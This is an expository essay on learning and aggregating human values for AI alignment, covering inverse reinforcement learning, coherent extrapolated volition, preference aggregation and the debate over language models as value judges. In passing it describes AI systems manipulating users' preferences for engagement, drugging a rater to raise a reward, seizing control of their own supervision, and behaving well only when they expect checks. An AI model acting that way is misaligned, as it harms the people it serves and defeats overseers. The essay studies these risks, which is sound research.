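A machine can match such a person very easily by recommending whatever they chose last time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if each reward is between 0 and 1 and the person's total regret after $T$ choices is at most $f(T)$, the regret from following these recommendations is at most:

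$$1 + f(T)$$

If the right choice also depends on the situation, the machine can recommend whatever the person last did in that situation. The 1 in the formula then becomes the number of possible situations.

But, as with any optimal behaviour, the choices don't show how much the person likes the options they don't choose. Someone who watches a thriller every night has no regret, whether they like only thrillers or every genre equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that for any method of inferring the full reward, there is some learner of this kind for whom the average error never shrinks to zero.

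In their other model, the person's estimates of their own rewards become accurate over time, but their choices stay noisy. The machine can then recover the full reward by counting how often the person chooses each option. Suppose someone's choices settle at 60% thrillers, 30% comedies and 10% westerns. With the noise set at the level in the Bradley-Terry model, the machine takes the logarithm of each share and subtracts the average of the three logarithms:

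| | Share | Logarithm | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrillers | 60% | −0.51 | 0.83 |
| Comedies | 30% | −1.20 | 0.14 |
| Westerns | 10% | −2.30 | −0.96 |

The early choices are misleading because the person was still finding out what they liked, but those choices make up a shrinking share of the total. If the person learns fast enough, the machine's average error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, apart from a factor that grows very slowly. The guarantee is weaker when the person rarely chooses some of the options.

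The results for the two kinds of learner fit together like this:

| What the machine tries to learn | Person whose average regret vanishes | Person whose estimates improve but whose choices stay noisy |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Possible | Conjectured |
| The full reward | Impossible in general | Possible |

The guarantee for the full reward needs strong assumptions: the machine must know how noisy the person's choices are, and the person must try every option and eventually judge all of them correctly. Someone who always overestimates how much they will enjoy a serious documentary, however many they watch, doesn't meet the last condition. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their noisy learner isn't a realistic model of human limitations, because a person would need to estimate every value perfectly to make errors in exactly the assumed way.

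### Incoherent values or imperfect pursuit

In all of these simulations and proofs, the researchers gave the person one fixed reward function. The difficulties, already severe, therefore come entirely from people pursuing coherent values imperfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't require contradictory values, so the dieter's behaviour alone wouldn't reveal her values even if they were perfectly coherent.

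When people's choices are inconsistent because they make mistakes, there is still a right answer about what they want, and better evidence about how people make mistakes can make it easier to find. If a student says she wants to finish a paper by Friday, and she has missed her last six deadlines by about a week, a machine can reasonably infer that she underestimates the work. It can apply that inference to her next paper without changing its estimate of what she wants.

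Incoherent values cause a different problem. The student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview chose Bet B but put a higher price on Bet A. His answers fit one planner and reward in which he values Bet B more and is bad at setting prices, and another in which he values Bet A more and is bad at choosing. If he has no settled ranking of the two bets, both explanations are wrong, and more research on his biases won't uncover a ranking. An IRL system would assign him one anyway and classify the answer that conflicts with it as an error. Someone has to decide which of his answers a machine should act on, or whether it should act on neither.

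Preferences that change over time can belong to either category. Evans and colleagues treat Alice's undiscounted utilities as her real values, which makes the doughnut a lapse. This is a normative assumption, since we could also say that she wanted different things at different times. *Strategic Attribute Learning* (2024), which studies what people choose to find out before deciding, suggests classifying these changes by their cause. The original utility function seems to be the right standard when someone's preferences shift because they give in to temptation, while the new one seems more appropriate when their circumstances have changed, such as through illness or becoming a parent.

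Most people would probably accept that rule, but a machine applying it has to distinguish one kind of change from the other. A woman who abandons her diet may have given in to temptation, or she may have had a child and decided that other things matter more. A record of what she eats could be the same in both cases.

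## Reflection and disagreement: whether there is one stable target

A machine can't determine from a record of what the woman eats whether she gave in to temptation or changed her mind. It could instead try to work out what she would want if she knew the relevant facts about her health and had time to think. If she would still choose the diet, eating the cake was probably a lapse, but if she would give up the diet, the machine should stop hiding the cake.

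Values are reflectively stable if the person who holds them would keep them after learning more and thinking longer. Moral philosophers have a related idea, reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous in 1971. A person reaches it by adjusting their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until they fit together. Suppose someone believes that people must always keep their promises, but also thinks a man should break a promise to meet a friend for lunch if he needs to drive an injured stranger to hospital. They might decide that promises give way to emergencies, then consider a promise to a dying friend and revise the principle again. They are in equilibrium when nothing they consider gives them a reason to change their principles or judgements further. This definition does not guarantee that there is only one equilibrium.

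People's present values are a risky target because they contain mistakes. Some are factual, such as wanting a medicine that doesn't work. Others look like mistakes only after people change their minds about what is right. In 1800 many people thought slavery was normal, and a powerful machine that learned their values and never updated them might have preserved it forever. Targeting the values people would hold after reflection allows for moral progress, but these are harder to learn because nobody has finished reflecting, so nobody's behaviour shows what they are.

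### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal to aim at the values people would hold on reflection. It starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls what a person wants in this sense their volition.

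Finding someone's volition usually takes more than correcting one fact. The machine would build a detailed model of each person's mind and predict what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the person they wish they were, and had grown up further alongside everyone else. The last condition is included because people change their values by talking to each other. The third condition matters in cases like Fred's plan to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would get stronger over the years. The machine would therefore leave the murder out of Fred's volition.

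Yudkowsky describes three ways such a prediction can be a poor guide. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that someone will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they had one and complain if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as they are now. Fred would immediately accept that he wants box B, but he might find the wishes of a vastly more intelligent Fred incomprehensible.

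The word "coherent" in the proposal's name refers to agreement between people, not to the coherence of one person's preferences. This agreement is not a majority vote, since a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The machine needs less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity towards a specific future. For example, if there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, the machine shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying all of it. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the machine should leave the options open, and if the whole prediction is too chaotic, it should shut down safely.

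Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about building these rules into the starting design. He worried that if people had to compromise on everything, they would find it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He meant the process only as a starting point that would work out what arrangement people would want and could then replace itself.

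The proposal is a short rule for finding complex values, but it requires a machine to learn how people respond to arguments and experiences as well as what they want now. The machine also has fewer ways to check its answers. It can tell Fred where the diamond is and see whether he changes his request, but nobody can observe what he would request after fifty more years of thinking. The machine's predictions of that request depend on its model of how people change, and many more observations of Fred as he is now might not reveal an error in that model.

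### Whether the route changes the destination

Carlsmith set out the main objection to this kind of target in 2021. If programmers wrote a robot's goal in a particular part of its memory, they could give the robot more knowledge and check that the goal was still the same. People have no separately stored goal to check. They have a tangle of desires, habits and beliefs, which reflection is supposed to turn into a consistent set of values. Nobody can test a method of reflection by checking whether it preserves a person's true values, because on this view the true values are whatever the right method produces.

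Someone therefore has to choose the method of reflection, and reasonable people could choose different ones. Giving a person all the relevant facts isn't enough, because the facts don't determine how much honesty matters compared with kindness. The person could choose the method, but they may be as torn about how to reflect as they are about what to value. Using the method they would choose after ideal reflection would be circular. A method also isn't justified just because people approve of it after going through it, since a person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might be grateful for the change.

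Even a single method can lead to different values if the order of the arguments matters. Suppose Maya gives equal weight to people's happiness and their achievements. She will hear an argument that achievements nobody enjoys are worthless, which can move her 20 percentage points towards happiness, and another that a life of bliss inside a machine would be empty, which can move her 20 points towards achievement. Each argument can persuade her only once, and only if she already gives its side at least half the weight. Whichever argument she hears first therefore raises its side to 70%, and the other then fails to persuade her.

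| | Weight on happiness at the start | After one argument | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hears the happiness argument first | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Hears the achievement argument first | 50% | 30% | 30% |

Both versions of Maya have heard the same arguments, and hearing them again would not change either one's position. Each can explain why the argument that failed to persuade her was weak. A designer could average the two positions and return to 50%, but neither version would agree with the result, and nothing in Maya's attitudes supports averaging. If a very powerful system optimizes for one version's views, the outcome may be vastly different from what it would have been under the other's.

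Carlsmith suggests that we can still use reflection by treating the people we might become as advisers whose opinions we weigh. On this view, some of what looks like discovering our values is choosing who to be. A machine can help us make that choice, but it can't find out the answer before we choose.

### The case for convergence

If people discover their values, the order in which they think about things might not matter in the long run. *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* points out that people often talk as though they can be wrong about what they want, as when someone pursues a career for years and then decides they were following a social script. It suggests that the brain's reward signals are evidence about a person's values, but not the values themselves.

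Its example is someone who eats escamoles for the first time and enjoys them, which is evidence that escamoles are good. Then they learn that escamoles are ant larvae and feel disgusted. Someone else tells them that escamoles are healthy, which raises their estimate of how good escamoles are without producing any new feeling, because they already believe that health is valuable. Later they reflect that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths. Their disgust probably came from that aversion, so it is weaker evidence about their values, and they partly return to their earlier opinion.

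If people learned about their values in exactly this way, the order of the evidence would make no difference. For two pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule gives:

$$P(V \mid e_1, e_2) \propto P(e_1, e_2 \mid V)\,P(V)$$

A person who follows this rule reaches the same result whether they taste the escamoles before or after learning what they are. Maya's values depend on the order because she isn't following it. She judges each argument by how well it fits her current opinion, and never corrects for the order in which she heard them. If there is a fact about what she values, a better way of reflecting would remove the effect of order.

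But the example also depends on deciding which feelings count. One person might dismiss their disgust as a reflex, while another might see a reluctance to eat insects as part of who they are. This is again the problem of separating values from biases, but now the person faces it as well as the machine.

A weaker case for convergence doesn't need a single endpoint. Many disagreements depend on facts, and people who learned the same facts might settle them. People also have similar needs and emotions. Carlsmith thinks that even if his possible future selves disagreed about a lot, hardly any would want to torture cats or fill the universe with helium. Yudkowsky similarly guesses that people's extrapolated wishes are most likely to agree where the need is most obvious. A machine could act on these points of agreement without knowing how every disagreement ends.

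People in many countries came to reject slavery, which is some evidence that moral views converge. But those countries influenced one another through trade, war and books, so they are not independent tests. Moral philosophers have thought carefully about the same questions for centuries and still disagree about whether a world with more happy people is better than one with fewer. This is some evidence against complete convergence, although none of them has had unlimited time or all the facts.

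Researchers could test for convergence by giving the same arguments to two randomly chosen groups in opposite orders and measuring the gap between their views as both heard more. If the gap shrank towards zero, that would be evidence for convergence. If it stayed the same after months of discussion, path-dependence would look more serious. They could repeat the experiment in different cultures and with different discussion formats. Even if the groups converged, the result would only cover the kind of reflection that people can do in months. It would be much weaker evidence about what people would think after a thousand years, or with far greater intelligence.

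### Arguments that undermine the starting point

Reflection might also lead people to reject many of the values they started with. In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider arguments that natural selection gave people their values for reasons that have nothing to do with moral truth. They compare this to learning that someone gave you a pill that made you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true by luck, but you would no longer have a good reason to hold it.

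Some philosophers use these arguments against particular values, such as the desire for revenge or the habit of putting oneself first, and others use them against all moral values. If the most ambitious version of the arguments is right, people can't make a reasonable guess about which values are correct. Telling a machine to follow the true moral theory doesn't avoid the problem, because the judgement that the machine should follow it is also a product of evolution.

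How much debunking arguments matter depends on the machine's target. If the machine should do what people would want on reflection, such an argument is one more thing they would consider, and the machine has to predict whether it would persuade them. If the machine should do what is really right, the argument casts doubt on the machine's evidence, because human choices and judgements might reveal very little about what is right. Some philosophers respond that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, much as facts about etiquette do.

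Dale and Saad acknowledge that debunking arguments are extremely controversial, but even an unsound argument can change what someone values. A machine that thinks about ethics for itself could accept a bad argument and abandon the values its designers gave it. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach, which builds on the idea of giving different moral views seats in an imagined parliament. This would stop a single persuasive argument from deciding everything, but someone would still have to decide how many seats each view gets.

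### When the terms of a value disappear

Learning more can also leave a value without a clear meaning. Soares's diamond-making machine has this problem when its new physics no longer treats atoms as basic objects. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis. An ontology here is the set of things and states in an agent's model of the world. If the agent replaces its model, a utility function defined over the old states gives it no way to judge the new ones.

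His proposed solution is to translate. For each state $s'$ in the new model, the agent works out which old states $s$ it most resembles, and takes a weighted average of their utilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\, U_{\text{old}}(s)$$

The weights $\phi$ come from comparing the two models. A good translation lets the agent use either model to work out the other's predictions about what will happen after each action and what the agent will see.

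de Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see when it is at either end, but the positions in between look the same. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best translation from ten runs of his program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, so the agent still wants to stand at the right-hand end.

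The translation is less helpful if the agent wanted to stand in the second position from the left. With de Blanc's figures, the second position in the new corridor keeps a utility of 1, but the middle position gets about 0.5 because it resembles the old second and third positions almost equally. The old goal included no distinction between these possibilities, so a formula has to supply one. He described his method as ad hoc, and it takes too much computation for large models.

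People have similar crises. Someone who values free will, for example, may become convinced that the brain follows physical laws. They might decide that free will never existed and stop caring about it. Or they might decide that they had cared all along about acting for their own reasons, which brains can still do. Both responses keep part of the old idea. To work out what this person would value after learning physics, a machine has to predict how they would respond, and their past choices may contain no evidence about that.

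### Systems that change what people want

An AI system that serves people's preferences can also influence them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person's reward function as changing over time, partly in response to what the system does. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, but if he sees them, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want to see more.

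Suppose the system scores each moment by what Bob wants at that moment. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, because Bob hates it, and each one after that scores 100. The total is zero after two theories and 100 after three. If doing nothing scores zero, a system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize long-term engagement have an objective much like this one.

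Using Bob's original preferences throughout would protect him in this case. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to convert him back if he lost interest. Serving someone's original preferences can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

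They compared eight possible objectives and found that every one either rewards undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful. The most cautious objective lets the system act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function the person might come to have. In Bob's case, the system therefore does nothing. Coherent extrapolated volition belongs to a group of objectives that pick one reward function as the correct one. A good choice can lead to good results, but the choice is a moral judgement that the model doesn't provide.

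Suppose the numbers stay the same, but Bob is now a child who hates piano lessons at first and will later love them. Many people would then want the system to influence him. The correct objective must therefore depend on something the mathematics leaves out, such as whether the influence helps Bob see something true or makes him worse at thinking.

This also makes it harder to use an AI system to help people reflect. If a system gets a higher score when Maya is satisfied, and it can supply happiness more easily than achievement, it has an incentive to present the happiness argument first. She would end up with stable values that she sincerely endorsed, but her endorsement wouldn't show that the system had treated her well. Still, Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because even without a theory of how to do it, people often help friends whose preferences change. An assistant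 might find acceptable compromises in the same way.

### Why refine values at all

London and Mohseni (2025) prove in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility. This is a reason not to leave people's values alone, even though reflection can go wrong in many ways. The result is similar to a standard one in decision theory, which says that free information about the world never makes a rational agent expect to do worse, because the agent can always ignore it.

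They also find that when one side in a conflict refines its values, both sides can benefit. For example, suppose two sisters both want the only orange in the house, so whatever one gets, the other loses. If one of them thinks about why she wants it and realizes she only needs the peel for a cake, her sister can have all the fruit, and neither has to give up anything she cares about.

The theorem supports giving people time to reflect before a machine acts on what they want. It doesn't imply that the two sisters will come to share values, or that one person would reach the same values however she reflected. Someone who refines her values may also discover that she disagrees with her neighbours more deeply than she thought.

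### Combining different people's values

Suppose that everyone does have stable values, and that a machine knows them all perfectly. It still has to decide what to do when people disagree. Three people on a town council want to spend some money on a park, a library or a swimming pool:

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Park | Library | Pool |
| Ben | Library | Pool | Park |
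| Cara | Pool | Park | Library |

Anna and Cara prefer the park to the library, Anna and Ben prefer the library to the pool, and Ben and Cara prefer the pool to the park. Each majority is two to one. Each person's preferences are coherent, but the group's majority preferences are circular, like the pizza eater's, so no utility function can represent them.

Other voting rules avoid the cycle, but in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that they all have some fault of this general kind. His theorem is about rules that take any set of individual rankings of three or more options and produce a complete, transitive ranking for the group. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

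1. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
2. The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
3. There is no dictator whose preferences always decide the group's.

Arrow's rules use only rankings, so one way to avoid his impossibility result is to measure how *strongly* people prefer things and add up the results. If Anna, Ben and Cara each give 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last, every option gets 3 points. But the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't fix the scale of a person's utility function. Multiplying all of Anna's numbers by ten describes her choices equally well, and the park, her first choice, then wins with 21 points. No amount of data about Anna's choices can determine whether her wishes should count for ten times as much as Ben's. To add utilities,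 the machine needs a moral assumption about how to weigh one person's preferences against another's.

### What a single reward model does with disagreement

Companies that train one reward model on many people's comparisons are combining those people's values, whether or not they mean to. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that when people's judgements depend on information the model isn't given, such as who is judging, standard preference learning ranks the options by a version of the Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by the share of comparisons it would win against a randomly chosen alternative.

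Suppose 60% of users rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Everyone always picks the answer they prefer:

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model gives B the highest score, although most users think A is the best answer. Without C in the data, A would have won by 60% to 40%. Nobody thinks C is the best answer, but including it changes the winner, which breaks the second of Arrow's conditions.

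B is sometimes the better choice. It may be a good compromise if the majority likes it almost as much as A. But suppose the majority values A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, while the minority values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0.8. The average value is 0.92 for A and 0.46 for B, so choosing B gives users half the value they could have had. Both cases produce the same comparisons, so the reward model can't distinguish them.

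In a 2025 paper, Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang studied how bad this can get. They measured an alignment method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. They assumed that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user chooses according to their own Bradley-Terry model, which multiplies the gap between two options' utilities by a number $\beta$. A higher $\beta$ means that users make fewer random errors. That usually helps when there is one user, but with many users it can hide how much each of them cares. If $\beta$ is 10, someone with a utility gap of 0.5 picks their favourite 99.3% of the time, and someone with a gap of 1 picks theirs 99.995% of the time. The second person cares twice as much, but the two people's choices look the same in a normal dataset.

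Gölz and colleagues proved that when $\beta$ is large, no method can guarantee a distortion much below $\beta/2$. Nash learning from human feedback achieves roughly that bound. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other answer would beat more than half the time. For the town council, that would mean choosing the park, library or pool at random with equal probability. Standard training on a single reward model has a distortion of at least about $\beta$. With the usual limit on how far the trained model may move from the original, its distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$ or have no upper bound, depending on how developers choose the pairs to compare.

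These are worst cases, and an ordinary set of users may lose much less. But they show that a developer can't overcome disagreement among users by collecting more comparisons of the same kind. Under these assumptions, comparisons from a single user would eventually reveal the right scores, but with many users, even knowing exactly how often the population picks each option can leave the best choice undetermined.

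### A distribution or a procedure

One response is to learn a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed this so that a wide range would show developers that people disagree or that the judgements mix different standards. They tested it on data that combined judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Being cautious about answers with a wide range made the reward model less likely to favour harmful answers to prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

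Developers can also learn a separate reward for each user, as some methods for reducing the amount of data needed already do. This works well when people can have different things, such as a blunt assistant for one user and a gentle one for another. But a town has to make a single decision about whether to build a pool. Even a complete distribution of the residents' values, though more accurate than a single average, doesn't determine how to combine them into that decision.

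That is a reason to look for a fair procedure, since people who disagree about taxes can still accept the result of the same election. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a procedure called Moral Graph Elicitation, in which a language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The interviews are meant to get past slogans and identify what each person thinks is worth paying attention to in that situation. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by following one of these values instead of another, and the researchers combine the judgements into a graph.

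People who would vote differently on abortion might agree that it is wiser to help a girl considering one talk to someone she trusts than to recite a rule to her. If so, the procedure finds agreement that a poll would miss. But judgements about wisdom could form a cycle, or two groups could each be sure that the other's values were less wise. The procedure would then need a rule for settling the conflict, and Arrow's theorem limits what any such rule can do.

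People can also disagree about procedures, including which voting system is best, so they can't settle the matter by voting under the best system. Some procedures are still better than others. Nearly everyone would reject one that ignored a unanimous preference, and a procedure that people can revise is safer than one they can't.

Minorities have the most to lose from a bad choice. Yudkowsky worried that, even after extrapolation, 80% of people might turn out to be selfish and might agree to take away the other 20%'s say in the future. He considered writing a list of rights into the machine to prevent this, but decided against it because he thought he would get at least three out of ten wrong. Instead, he suggested that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome before the machine acted. The judge could approve the outcome or switch the machine off, but could not change the outcome.

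## Understanding values and acting on them: the evidence from language models

A language model can already do part of the job of Yudkowsky's Last Judge, because it can evaluate any outcome that someone describes to it. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in March 2023, could explain why blowing up a building is a bad way to rescue the woman inside. The user of the Outcome Pump had no way to give the device that judgement.

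### Barnett's argument

Later in 2023, Barnett argued that this should change people's minds about part of the alignment problem. His argument has four steps:

1. GPT-4 can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, at least when someone describes them in text.
2. People can use this ability directly, by asking about an outcome and reading the answer.
3. MIRI's researchers had said that it would be hard to obtain a function that does this, mainly because human values are complex.
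4. Value specification has therefore turned out to be easier than they claimed.

Barnett claimed that GPT-4 openly and fairly reliably answers questions about whether outcomes are good, and that developers could use its answers as a rough value function. Many readers overlooked the step from understanding human values to answering openly. A system that understood human values perfectly would still be useless for judging outcomes if it lied or refused to answer.

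For the third step, Barnett relied on what MIRI's researchers had written and said. Soares had warned in his paper on value learning that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would not be easy. In a 2017 talk, Soares discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called the scene fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, partly because Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. GPT-4 generally did what its users meant rather than what they literally typed, so Barnett didn't expect AI systems in the near future to fail dramatically at tasks like filling a cauldron.

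Barnett said he was not arguing that GPT-4 cares about human values, and he thought getting a system to act on good judgements was probably the hard part of alignment. He also didn't think value specification was completely solved.

Barnett's standard was the judgement of an ordinary person, which some readers thought was too low. He replied that the user in the essay about the burning building would be making an ordinary person's judgements. Yudkowsky has written that when he calls alignment extremely difficult, he means that current techniques aren't on course even to stop a powerful AI from killing everyone, not that it is difficult to match human values exactly.

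### Getting a target into a system's preferences

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of, but he thought that the more detailed a target is, the harder it is to get into the system's preferences. He later added this distinction between predicting and preferring to the top of his essay.

He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need ball bearings, but smoother ones shouldn't make people much more hopeful that anyone can build it. He admitted that GPT-4 had surprised him, and that he hadn't written his earlier explanations with such a system in mind.

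Barnett thought that a usable value function would also make the problem of motivation easier. Designers would only have to make an AI care about the output of that function, which takes very little information to refer to, instead of something as long and detailed as human values.

Yudkowsky answered that nobody can simply plug a function into an AI, because something physical has to compute it. If the score comes from a person pressing a button, for example, an AI optimizing for a high score has an incentive to drug the person. Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors could stay in control. He argued that checking a plan is usually easier than coming up with one, and that people can use other AI tools to help. GPT-4's good answers to moral questions give little evidence about who is right, since GPT-4 wasn't powerful enough to seize control of its own supervision.

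Another participant compared the situation to growing meat from cow cells. Suppose a cell line needs about 500 particular genetic variants to grow well in a vat, and someone publishes a formula that scores any genome for this purpose. The lab can now refer to the target in one line. But if it has no precise way to change the cells' genomes, the formula doesn't make the cells any more likely to end up with the right variants.

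This analogy is good if developers have little control over what a system learns to pursue. A critic of MIRI's position thought that was a fair assumption when Yudkowsky wrote his early essays, but not in 2024, because researchers had since proposed several ways to direct a system using concepts it has already learned. It is still unclear whether those proposals would work on a much more capable system.

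Defenders of Yudkowsky's position also relied on his contrast between facts and goals, arguing that an AI with half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the other half. One critic replied that training creates that pressure. If a model learns never to lie, even to Nazis to protect someone, its trainers can penalize that mistake next. But trainers can only penalize mistakes they notice.

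### Bensinger's phone call

Rob Bensinger, a long-time colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI, thought that a short reference to a value function proved very little. A few lines of code could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, but nobody would think that this solved much of the alignment problem.

Other participants pointed out that a stranger on the phone would be slower than a very capable AI, would understand less, and would lack the context of each decision. A language model that is part of the AI wouldn't have these problems, because it could use the AI's own model of the world and follow its reasoning at every step.

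This is a strong reply to the phone analogy, but Bensinger was also asking how the model's answers would help people control a superintelligence. One answer was that developers could make an AI think in written language that people could read. Bensinger agreed that this was worth trying, and MIRI had worked on a similar idea, but he disagreed that it solved a major part of the problem.

### Whether good judgements are good targets

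Soares had a different objection, that the hard part of specification is finding something that stays good when a very powerful system optimizes for it. He doubted that anyone could work this out from a large set of correct answers to moral dilemmas. GPT-4 can say that you should call an ambulance if Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but Soares never thought that questions like this were the hard part.

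He didn't think ordinary people could do this directly either. Their common sense wouldn't be enough to describe an ideal future in the detail a superintelligence would need to build it. But he thought sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, by telling the machine to find out what people would want, and he suspected that this was the right way to deal with the complexity of values.

An indirect instruction still has to refer to the right thing. "Do what careful people would want on reflection" is a different instruction from "do what this language model predicts careful people would want on reflection." If the model's predictions about how people reflect are slightly wrong, the errors could grow over a long period of imagined reflection and lead to a very different future. Reward models have a related weakness. In tests by Gao and colleagues, optimizing against a reward model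 improved results at first, but optimizing hard against it eventually made them worse.

Barnett thought that Soares was underestimating GPT-4, which he said could discuss many finer points of human morality. He asked Soares to predict something specific that people can do and models wouldn't be able to do by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like coherent extrapolated volition. However, most people would also fail this test, which, as Soares acknowledged, measures original thinking about alignment more than knowledge of what people value.

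### Short pointers to the wrong thing

If a system already has an accurate concept of what people value, a short pointer to that concept might be enough to give it a good goal. This is the best reason to think the complexity of human values matters less than it used to.

One alignment researcher pointed out that better world models make *wrong* goals easier to point to as well. Suppose it takes 40 bits to point to human values and 30 bits to point to some other goal that would produce equally good behaviour during training. If training favours shorter descriptions, and each extra bit halves a goal's chances, the odds favour the wrong goal by:

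$$2^{40-30} = 1{,}024 \text{ to } 1$$

If a better world model shortens the two pointers to 20 and 10 bits, the odds are still 1,024 to 1. The odds depend on the difference between the lengths, and nobody knows how large that difference is or which goal has the shorter pointer.

Real training may not favour short descriptions in this way. Developers also choose the examples and rewards, so they can rule out many of the wrong goals, but they can't easily rule out a goal that leads a system to behave well because it expects people to be checking. The wrong goal could also be fairly harmless. For example, the researcher thought pure prediction might be relatively easy to specify as a goal.

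### Which disagreements matter now

Some of this dispute is about what MIRI's researchers used to believe. Barnett thinks they once treated specification as a hard problem in its own right, and the passages he cites are good evidence for this. Yudkowsky and Soares say they were always mainly worried about motivation. The abstract of Soares's paper supports them, because in it he warns that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting as they intended. MIRI's researchers could easily have believed both problems were hard. They have also acknowledged that AI systems got good at language earlier than they expected.

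Settling all of this could still leave open how hard alignment is. The more important disagreements are about whether ordinary human judgement is accurate enough for a powerful system to optimize, and whether developers can make a system act on that judgement.

People also disagree about how much we can infer about a model's motivation from its behaviour. Some critics ask how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts people's preferences without sharing them, when developers can change its behaviour and see the results. One participant who was sympathetic to MIRI accepted that current models care about people's preferences, but worried that a more powerful system might also care about something else, or might stop behaving well once it was optimizing much harder.

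Barnett seems to be right that people can now get reasonable judgements about everyday outcomes from language models without writing down a theory of value. This is progress on specification that the original argument gave little reason to expect so soon. But his argument doesn't show that it is safe to optimize for those judgements when they contain small errors, and he never claimed that it solved the problem of motivation.

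### How well models judge outcomes

Later research mostly supports the claim that models can predict ordinary moral judgements. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with people's average ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. However, an average can hide disagreement. If half of the people rate an action 1 out of 5 and the other half rate it 5, a model's rating of 3 matches the average exactly, even though nobody chose it.

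Models seem to be less reliable on difficult dilemmas. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported that language models were more inclined than people to favour doing nothing over acting. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could depend on how a question was worded. For example, a model with this tendency might answer "no" both when asked whether you should report a friend's crime and when asked whether you should keep quiet about it.

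In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested newer models on comparisons with a fairly clear answer. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to turn each outcome in a set into a "ladder" of seven versions, from least to most desirable. A ladder about conservation might start with saving a few animals and end with saving a whole species. When shown two versions from the same ladder, the models chose the better one 97% of the time on average. But these were easy cases, because the researchers had kept only ladders that GPT-5.5 also ranked in the intended order.

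Some systems also use language models to turn a particular person's plain-language description of their preferences into numbers that another program can use. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one set of dollar values could explain a model's average judgements. For example, if a model judges that one flat is worth $200 a month more to someone than a second, and the second is worth $100 more than a third, it should value the first at $300 more than the third. The judgements were not consistent, and even consistent judgements could still have been wrong about the person.

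A model can therefore have good moral common sense without giving developers a precise value function. For many uses, such as warning people about an obviously harmful plan, common sense is enough. But a system that searches through millions of plans needs a judge that scores them consistently. Otherwise, it may choose a plan only because the judge happened to give it an unusually high score.

### Training on written principles

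Developers can also influence a model's behaviour with fairly short written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic described in 2022, a model writes an answer, criticizes it according to a principle such as avoiding harm, and rewrites it. Developers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and developers use those comparisons to train a reward model. In Anthropic's tests, people judged the resulting assistant to be less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. Anthropic still used human judgements of how helpful the answers were.

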